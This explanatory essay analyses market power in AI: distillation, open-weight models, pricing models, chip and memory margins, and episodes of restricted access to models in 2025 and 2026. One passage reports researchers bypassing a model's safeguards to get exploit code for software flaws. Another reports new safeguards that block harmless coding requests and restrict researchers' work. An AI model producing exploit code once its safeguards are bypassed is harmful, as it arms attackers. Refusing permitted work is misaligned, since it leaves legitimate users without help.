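Open models may stay close to closed ones partly because of distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and adjusts the student's parameters until it answers in a similar way. A developer who can also see the probability the teacher gave each possible next word can train the student more precisely, by matching those probabilities. If the teacher gives word w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces the sum over all words of p(w)·log(p(w)/q(w)), which is zero when the two models agree exactly. Companies that sell access to closed models usually hide most of these probabilities, so outsiders have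 to train on the text of the answers.

In July 2026 senior US officials claimed to have evidence that rivals were distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026). On 8 September, The Next Web reported, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

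If the agencies are right, every answer a closed developer sells helps competitors catch up, and the developer cannot prevent this entirely without losing its customers. That would make lasting control of models harder. It would also mean that some open models are good partly because of the closed models they compete with. The gap between open and closed models would therefore widen if closed developers blocked suspicious accounts or kept their best models for internal use, or if governments punished the companies that copy.

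How much the gap would widen depends on how much distillation contributes. Zvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this is far from the whole explanation for Kimi K3. The model was the largest open one yet, which accounts for many of its gains, and its estimated capability was exactly on trend for Chinese models. On that evidence, a successful crackdown on distillation would probably slow the followers but not stop them.

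The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is also falling. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compares a small open model from Alibaba, Qwen 3.5-35B, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two were level on some tests, but the open model cost $0.10 per million input tokens and Claude cost $3.00. The models may not be equally useful, since a selection of tests can hide weaknesses. Mozilla found a similar pattern on one test of working with computer commands, where GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 at less than a fifth of the cost. As older abilities get cheaper, more companies can offer them, though only a few can offer the newest.

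New suppliers are making less difference in chips. Nvidia has several rivals, but TSMC manufactures the chips that Google and AMD design, so switching to them does not reduce dependence on TSMC. China has spent heavily on new factories for older types of chip, but the combined market share of its three largest foundries fell from about 9.7 per cent in 2022 to 8.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

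### LeCun and Amodei on open models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects the models underlying most AI products to become a commodity, with many sellers offering much the same thing. In a 2026 speech at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he compared AI to the early internet. In the late 1990s, someone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, ordinary hardware running free software had replaced them. LeCun thinks open AI will win for the same reasons, because it is cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that in 2025 he predicted one or two open platforms would dominate, as the free operating system Linux does. Even with a huge market share, such a platform couldn't be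 used to exclude others, since anyone could copy it.

LeCun admits that today's language models need enormous computing power and that many countries have lost, or are losing, the race to build them. In response, he points to Project Tapestry, in which organisations around the world would jointly train a model. Each would keep its own data and use its own machines, sharing only the resulting parameters. He also argues that a new kind of AI, better at dealing with the physical world, will reopen the race, and he has founded a company to develop such systems.

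Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the opposing view in a post on X in August 2026. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, whatever governments do. In his view, open weights help a little, but they "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", roughly the leading AI developers and perhaps the hardware companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that Amodei distinguished this from predicting that only one or a few companies would survive. In July he had agreed that open models can widen access, increase competition and give customers more control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

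Amodei was replying to the investor Gavin Baker. TechFeed, summarising a report by the technology site The Decoder, quotes Baker's view that the only two ways to handle a dangerous technology are to let a few companies and politicians control it or to spread it as widely as possible. Amodei called that a false choice, because fair rules can limit the power of large companies. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control. Amodei says Anthropic has never asked for a ban.

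Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia, which launched a public letter in defence of open weights, has committed $26 billion to building its own open models, and Il Foglio points out that every downloaded copy needs chips to run.

LeCun's precedent gives Amodei some support. Free software beat Sun partly because many manufacturers sold cheap, nearly identical servers to run it on, whereas AI processors are scarce and expensive, and most come from one foundry. The success of Linux also didn't keep control of computing spread among many companies. Businesses gradually stopped running their own servers and rented them from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three companies run their clouds largely on Linux, which is free, and collect most of the revenue from renting out servers.

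But Amodei is probably wrong about who gains from open models. For now, they shift power mainly to cloud and chip companies. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers' share is growing, however, and could become much larger within a few years.

Open models also change what the owners of machines can do. Only Anthropic and the clouds it has approved can offer Claude, but any company with enough processors can offer Kimi, so a hospital that dislikes one host's terms can get the same model from another. The hosts may still be large companies, but none of them can withdraw the model everywhere or alter every copy. LeCun is therefore right that open weights weaken developers' control over models, though they leave the concentration of hardware largely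 untouched, as Amodei argues. Amodei also wants tighter limits on sending advanced chips and chip-making equipment to authoritarian governments, for national security reasons. Those limits might prolong the concentration of hardware, because they would also hold back the Chinese foundries that might one day compete with TSMC.

### Railways and electricity

Like AI, railways and electricity needed huge investments before they earned anything, and both industries became concentrated.

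Dozens of companies built America's railways, but by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. Many towns had only one line, because a second would have cost nearly as much as the first and split the traffic. Companies often charged those towns more per mile than cities where several lines competed. Congress began to regulate the companies in 1887, and lorries took much of their business from the 1920s. Rival railways did little to end the companies' power. In Britain, an Act of Parliament merged about a hundred railway companies into four in 1923.

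Around 1900, many American factories generated their own electricity, much as a company today might run an open-weight model on its own servers. Large power stations then became so efficient that buying electricity was usually cheaper, and by 1930 most factories bought theirs, though they could still have generated it themselves. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up such groups.

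In both industries, control lasted for decades, and only new laws or a different technology weakened it. That supports premise 1 for hardware. The electricity case also suggests that open models could remain freely available while most people keep renting AI from a few large suppliers.

Control of AI is less secure than control of railways or electricity. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, which was not possible with a railway. Suppliers can also compete across great distances, since a data centre in Ireland can serve a hospital in Portugal, whereas a railway could serve only the towns its track reached. AI equipment goes out of date within a few years as new processors overtake old ones, while track and power stations last for decades. According to Second Thoughts, the world's supply of AI compute has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, so almost all of it is recent.

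A company therefore has to keep investing to hold its lead, and the industry now invests nearly $1 trillion a year. This gives challengers regular chances to overtake, but so far the largest companies have used their money to take most of those chances themselves. The five biggest owners of compute increased their share during the boom, and TSMC won most of the foundry business that Samsung lost.

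## How prices divide the gains between owners and users

A company can dominate a market and still leave most of the gains to its customers. Under premise 2 of the soft prison argument, controllers can set the price of everyone else's access to AI. How much they gain from doing so depends on the market's structure, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose people can subscribe to an AI service for a monthly fee. The keenest user would pay up to $100, the next $99, and so on. Economists write this as an inverse demand curve:

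P = 100 − Q

Here Q is the number of subscribers and P is the price at which that many people sign up. The marginal cost of serving one more subscriber is $20, which covers computing time and electricity. So 80 people value the service at more than the $20 it costs to provide.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what users would have paid and what they did pay. On a graph, it is the triangle between the demand curve and the price, with an area of ½ × Q × (100 − P). If all 80 people subscribe, the service creates a total gain of ½ × 80 × 80 = $3,200 a month. The table shows how that gain is divided in five kinds of market. The last column shows the gain lost when people who value the service at more than $20 go without it.

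| Market | Price | Subscribers | Users gain | Owners earn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Three equal firms | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 200 |
| One monopolist | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| One monopolist selling to another | 80 | 20 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| A monopolist charging each user their full valuation | 20 to 100 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |

### From competition to monopoly

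If many companies offer identical services, any company that charges more than $20 loses its customers to a cheaper rival. The price settles at $20 and users keep the whole $3,200.

A monopolist with a single price has to lower it for everyone to attract one more subscriber. Its profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q is 40. It charges $60 and earns $40 from each of 40 subscribers, or $1,600. Those subscribers gain $800 in total. The 40 people who value the service at between $20 and $60 go without, so $800 of possible gain is lost. Even a monopolist in this example keeps only half of the possible gain.

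The true loss could be larger than $800, because willingness to pay depends on income. A poor patient might be priced out even though medical advice matters more to her than to someone who would pay $90.

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out what happens when a few firms each choose how much to supply. If two of three firms supply 40 subscriptions between them, the third faces a demand curve of P = 60 − q and earns (40 − q) × q. It earns the most by supplying 20. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so the three firms together serve 60 people at $40 and earn $400 each. With n equal firms, users get (n/(n + 1))² of the $3,200. That is 25 per cent with one firm, 56 per cent with three and 69 per cent with five, so the first few rivals make the most difference.

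Two firms can be enough to bring the price down to $20 if they compete on price and each could serve every customer, because they will keep undercutting each other. Cournot's model fits AI developers better for now, because they are short of compute and could not serve all their rivals' customers.

The table leaves out the cost of training the model. At a price of $20, a developer recovers none of it. If training costs each of the three firms $400, they make no profit. Users still gain $1,800, but the $1,200 that the firms collected goes to researchers and the suppliers of chips and electricity.

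### Falling prices and thin profits

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 tracked the price of using a model that scores as well as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, on a broad test of knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024, a factor of about 280. Cheaper computing explains some of that drop, but the monopolist in the example would charge $50 even if its costs fell to zero. Although monopolists facing other demand curves would pass on more of their savings, a drop this large is hard to explain without rivals and newer models taking customers away.

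The newest models are also getting cheaper, though by less. Tom's Hardware reports that a task costs about 40 per cent less with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and that typical work costs about 25 per cent less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Anthropic says it did this through lower prices and better efficiency "while preserving our margins". Customers therefore gained mainly from cheaper production.

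Those margins are high. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. The monopolist in the example keeps 67 cents. Anthropic's margin excludes the cost of training new models, which helps explain how it can be so high when the company has several strong competitors. Models released in the six months to September brought in over 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, a finance newsletter's reading of the company's filing. A developer whose products age that quickly has to treat training almost as a running cost. To illustrate, OnlyCFO counts an admittedly arbitrary half of research and development as a cost of sales, which cuts the first-half margin to about 55.5 per cent.

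Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a scheme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a margin of 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter, but this figure also leaves out pay in shares.

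Customers received some of the difference. Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may have forced it to lower prices. But suppliers received much more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at about $10 billion in the quarter, which is 59% of its revenue.

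### Who is owed $895 billion

Anthropic normally books compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded what it had booked in 2026, it had to pay whatever price short-term suppliers asked. It has since tried to avoid a repeat by signing purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, some lasting until 2045.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists Anthropic's largest obligations: about $161 billion for equipment leased from the chip company Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year.

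The terms of Anthropic's computing contracts matter as much as the totals. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. If the price of AI falls faster than Anthropic expects, Anthropic bears the loss, while Google and Amazon are still paid the minimum. SpaceX carries more of the risk because either side can end its deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

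Part of these payments covers the suppliers' costs of building and powering the data centres. Another part is rent, or income above what was needed to bring an input into use, which a supplier can earn when the input is scarce or protected from competition. This rent is easiest to see further up the supply chain.

### Chips and memory

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, which means it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. It spent only 8 cents of each dollar of revenue on research, sales and administration. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix (2026) had an even higher operating margin in the quarter to September, keeping 80 per cent of its revenue as operating profit.

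| Company | Main product | Revenue ($bn) | Operating profit ($bn) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Memory | 78 | 62 | 80% |
| Nvidia | AI processors | 116 | 78 | 67% |
| Anthropic | AI models | 17 | −0.6 | −3% |

In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC's operating margin was about 51 per cent and AWS's was about 35 per cent. So the makers of processors and memory in this chain have kept the largest share of their revenue, followed by the foundry, the cloud provider and the model developer.

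Market share is a poor guide to that ranking. TSMC dominates its stage of the chain more than SK hynix does, since SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron all make large amounts of memory. Three equal firms in Cournot's example keep 50 cents of each dollar after marginal cost. SK hynix keeps more because memory is in short supply. Its selling prices for DRAM, the working memory in servers and computers, rose by nearly 30 per cent in one quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*. The company regards its DRAM as effectively sold out through 2029, as Korea JoongAng Daily reports in *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*.

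Scarcity can produce the same price as monopoly. Suppose the companies in the example together have only enough equipment for 40 subscribers. However hard they compete, the price will be $60, because at any lower price more than 40 people would want the service. The owners earn $1,600 and users gain $800, as they do under a monopolist. But the two cases call for different remedies. Splitting up a monopolist could lower the price, but splitting up companies that are already operating at full capacity would have no effect until someone built more capacity.

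Competitors eventually add capacity, and rents from scarcity can disappear quickly. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, when demand for memory slumped. It is now expanding its factories, although it expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 because advanced plants are difficult and slow to build.

This shortage has raised Nvidia's component costs, and the company is honouring orders at the old prices. It therefore expects its gross margin to slip to between 71 and 72 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. It plans to charge more in its next financial year but forecasts only a partial recovery, to 72 or 73 per cent. The monopolist in the example would also absorb part of a cost increase, raising its price from $60 to $65 if its marginal cost rose from $20 to $30.

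Nvidia's customers hope to weaken its position by designing their own processors. When an analyst asked Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from those chips, she avoided a direct answer. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term memory contracts, which may leave less memory for companies designing rival chips.

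### When each stage adds a markup

Subscribers pay the AI developer, which pays a cloud company, which pays Nvidia, which pays SK hynix. If several of these companies have market power, users can end up worse off than under a single monopolist.

Suppose one company controls all the compute in the example and sells it to the only developer. Providing the compute costs the company $20 per subscriber. If the developer pays w for each subscriber, its most profitable price is (100 + w)/2, and (100 − w)/2 people subscribe. The compute company therefore earns (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2, which is largest when w is $60. The developer then charges $80 and only 20 people subscribe. Users gain $200, the compute company earns $800 and the developer earns $400.

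This leaves both the companies and their users worse off. The two companies earn $1,200 together, whereas a merged company would have charged $60 and earned $1,600. Economists call this problem double marginalisation, and it arises because each company raises its price without counting the sales that the other will lose. A company that owns several stages can therefore be better for users than a chain of separate monopolists. Google, for instance, does not pay Nvidia's markup on the processors it designs itself. But such a company may also have reasons to treat rival developers badly.

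Separate companies can avoid the problem with a contract that charges the developer $20 per subscriber plus a large fixed fee. The developer will then set its price at $60, as a merged company would. Anthropic's minimum-purchase contracts work somewhat like this. Once Anthropic owes Google the money, leaving the processors idle saves it nothing, so it has a strong reason to sell more. Suppliers can thus take a large part of a developer's profits without driving users' prices up to $80. When a developer buys compute short-term, by contrast, each additional customer may require another expensive purchase.

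The cloud companies also collect money for reselling Claude, as Hindustan Times explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware estimates that partners' fees and marketing reduced what Anthropic kept of each dollar from 85 cents to 66 cents in the first half of 2026.

### Charging each user a different price

The monopolist in the example wastes $800 because it can't lower its price for one person without lowering it for all. If it knew the most each person would pay, it could charge the person willing to pay the most $100, the next $99, and so on down to $20. All 80 people would get the service, but the owner would take the whole $3,200, leaving users no better off than if the service did not exist.

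Even two prices help the owner considerably. If it charges about $73 to the 27 users willing to pay the most and $47 to the next 27, it earns roughly $2,130 and users gain about $710. About 13 more people get the service than under a single price, but users as a group gain less.

AI companies already sort customers to some extent by how much they will pay. They offer subscriptions at several levels and negotiate discounts with large customers. Anthropic has about 250 customers that have each spent more than $10 million in a year. These methods still reveal far too little to identify the most each person would pay. A company whose AI personal assistant handled someone's shopping, messages and accounts could estimate that amount much more closely, as Varoufakis fears.

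Knowing the most a user would pay helps a company little if the user can easily leave. When a second company offers an equally good assistant for $40, the first can't charge anyone more than $40, even someone who would have paid $100. The danger arises when a company has this knowledge and switching is hard. A user who would lose years of stored context by moving might pay another $30 a month to stay, and the assistant's owner might know it.

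### What users have gained so far

To estimate what AI is worth to its users, rather than what they pay for it, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson ran online experiments to find out how much money Americans would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. In *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2025, they calculated that this came to about $97 billion for 2024, based on about 82 million users. The main providers earned about $7 billion in the United States that year. By early 2026, the annual gain to American consumers had reached $172 billion, according to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026.

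According to the 2024 figures, users kept more than 90 per cent of the value. That share is probably too high, because people usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Investors were also covering some of the costs. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue barely exceeded the cost of serving its customers, and it also spent heavily on research. Shareholders therefore funded part of the users' gain, and they will want that money back.

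Consumer surveys also miss most of the recent growth in revenue, which has come from businesses using AI to write software and do office work. Anthropic's existing customers now spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. They must expect to benefit, but OnlyCFO doubts that most of them have yet seen the faster growth or lower costs that would justify the expense. A business that does gain may keep the money as profit, or may have to pass it on in lower prices if its competitors use the same tools.

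### Nordhaus's 2 per cent

When an innovation lowers the cost of making something, the innovator can keep some of the saving only while prices fall by less than costs. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, compared productivity with profits in American businesses from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators initially kept about 7 per cent of the gain. He judged that competition then reduced those profits by about 20 per cent a year. Over the whole life of an innovation, innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of its value to society, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

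A simple formula comes close to his result. If the innovator starts with a share a of the gain, its share shrinks at a rate d, society goes on benefiting for ever, and r is the rate at which people discount the future, then

share kept = a × r/(r + d)

With a at 7 per cent, d at 20 per cent and r at 9 per cent, the innovator keeps 2.2 per cent.

Nordhaus used the dot-com boom to show how badly investors can misjudge the share of gains that companies keep. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion. By his estimates, that rise would have been justified if the companies could keep 90 per cent of the gains they created. Valuing an AI developer also requires an assumption about the share it will keep, including when press reports valued Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion in October 2026.

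AI might not follow the historical average. Nordhaus measured what innovators earned by selling better or cheaper products, but a company with a far better model might not sell it. It could use the model to design drugs or trade shares, and keep the proceeds. His average also includes many innovations that were easy to copy, while leading-edge chips are hard to copy. A company that owns something scarce can also collect rent from other people's innovations, as memory makers are doing now.

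The formula helps separate these cases. Suppose a developer captures half the value of a new model at first, far more than Nordhaus's 7 per cent, but loses nearly two-thirds of its advantage every six months. Then d is 2, and the developer keeps about 2 per cent. A bottleneck owner that also starts with half, but whose advantage shrinks by only 5 per cent a year, keeps 32 per cent. Therefore, how long a company can hold a bottleneck matters far more than how much it can charge in a good year.

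Model developers are much closer to the 2 per cent case. Their products become outdated within months, and the open-weight models behind them limit what they can charge for older abilities. Nvidia and SK hynix are taking a large share of what the industry spends and may continue to for several years, but shortages and technical leads in the chip industry have ended before. Despite their prices, a given level of AI ability has still become cheaper. Premise 2's claim about prices is therefore true of some hardware at present, but mostly untrue of models. To keep nearly all the gains, an owner would need an ability that nobody could copy, enough knowledge to charge each user the most they would pay, and users with nowhere else to go, and no AI company has all three today.

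## Who is allowed to use advanced AI

Premise 2 of the soft prison argument covers access as well as price. Lower prices don't help customers whom developers refuse to serve, and people willing to pay have lost access to leading models several times since 2025. Sometimes the developer chose to refuse them, and sometimes the US government told it to. Developers short of compute also have to choose whom to serve first, and the largest developers forbid customers to use their models to build competing models.

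### Refusal by a company

Windsurf makes a coding assistant that offers models from several developers. In June 2025 Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct supply of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, according to a statement Windsurf issued at the time (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025). Windsurf was willing to keep paying. It could get some Claude capacity from other hosts, but not enough at such short notice, so it withdrew the models from free users unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts. It also offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

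Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He thought it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that compute was short. The takeover fell through in July, and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf. By 16 July, about six weeks after the cut, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

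That September, Anthropic refused a much broader group of customers, also because of who owned them. It already barred customers in China and some other countries, but companies from those places could still subscribe through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those places, including all majority-owned companies. A Singapore firm with a majority owner in Shanghai therefore cannot buy Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

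Anthropic said it banned China-controlled firms because Chinese law can force companies to share data and help the intelligence services, and because competitors could train their own models on Claude's answers. The ban had no end date, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at risk in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI doesn't offer its products in China either. According to RTÉ, this has encouraged Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own models, and some people in China reach ChatGPT or Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

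In April 2026 Anthropic did not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access only to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In June it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

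On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released a comparable model to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block risky requests. Approved partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of fuller access.

### Terms against building competitors

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI has a similar rule for the output of its models. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. OpenAI's staff had used Claude for coding and compared its answers with those of their own models. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking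 and safety tests.

OpenAI lost little, because it had leading models of its own. The rule is a bigger obstacle for a small developer that needs good AI to write code and produce training data, because the best suppliers are the companies it hopes to compete with. Such a developer may have to use open-weight models instead, if their licences allow it.

A developer can also limit what a model will do for certain users. When Fable 5 came out, AI researchers complained that it restricted their work. Fortune (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Customers may take longer to notice such a limit than a cancelled contract, since they can still use the model for other things.

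### Refusal ordered by a government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days. The order states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

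Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and noted that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

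The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the ban did little to stop attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

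S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export-control agency later told Congress the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were more keen to punish the company than worried about the model.

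On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. According to Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models*, legal experts and advocacy groups complained that nobody outside the government knew how it had chosen them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Fable 5 was also slightly less useful than before, because its new safeguards block harmless coding requests more often and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

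Throughout the shutdown, customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's, but most could not use OpenAI's newest one. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a source who said that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" abilities. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after further government testing.

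A White House official told Axios in its *Scoop* (2026) on the launch that "no such permission is required or granted". Two think tanks disagree. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just punished a competitor. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

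OpenAI's case is less clear-cut, because the company had been working with officials on the release since before the government acted against Anthropic. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Any developer that receives such a request now knows that the government may act against it if it refuses.

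Competition protects customers much better when a company refuses to serve them than when a government blocks their access. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, Windsurf could still offer its users Gemini. In the last days of June 2026, most people could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6, because the same government had authority over both developers.

### Rationing when compute is short

Developers with too little compute often ration access instead of raising prices until demand falls to what they can supply. They cap how much each subscriber can use or choose who gets new capacity first. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers on several plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After that, they had to buy credits to use it. OpenAI announced a very fast version of its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras chips, but planned to offer it only to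 selected customers until it had more capacity.

The usage cap was mainly a matter of price, since subscribers could pay for more Fable. Customers left out of the Cerebras launch could not buy the same speed from OpenAI, although the ordinary version of Sol was due to be available to everyone.

### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, predicts that access to the best models will become scarce and selective. He sees three causes that reinforce one another.

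The first reason to restrict access is security. Developers will withhold models that could help criminals carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons. They will also want to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, because a developer cannot easily recover its research costs if a model can be copied within six months. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and more limits on who can connect to a model directly.

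The second is scarce compute. A software company can sell another copy of a finished program at almost no cost, so it wants as many customers as possible. Each answer from an AI model, however, takes up processors that could be doing something else. In the earlier subscription example, there is equipment for only 40 people and the price is $60, so admitting a 41st means turning away someone who pays $60. The full cost of serving the newcomer is therefore $60, not just the $20 running cost. Leicht concludes that a country cannot rely on its value as a market to secure access when American companies could use the same processors.

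He doesn't think falling costs will solve the problem. Next year a model as good as Mythos might be very cheap, but its successor would be expensive, and companies in close competition need the best model available.

The third cause is the US government. Leicht expects that once officials help decide who gets a model, they will use that power for other purposes, such as trade negotiations. In the future he describes, American security agencies would get each new model first, then trusted US companies, then firms that passed strict checks. Everyone else would use it through limited products such as chatbots, and would get unrestricted access only when the next generation was on its way.

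### How well the prediction has held up

Leicht was right about who would go first. In June 2026 the US government helped to decide who could use new models, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. But most of the restrictions were short:

| Restriction | Who decided | Who was shut out | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf's direct supply of Claude | Anthropic | Windsurf and its users | About 6 weeks |
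| Ban on Chinese-owned companies | Anthropic | Those companies, anywhere in the world | No end date |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Everyone except about 50, later 200, organisations | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 | US government | Everyone | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Everyone except a small group | 13 days |

More than a billion people use AI, and the current leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, is on sale to the public. Developers have a strong reason to release models quickly, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than about six months old. A nine-week delay takes up about a third of those six months.

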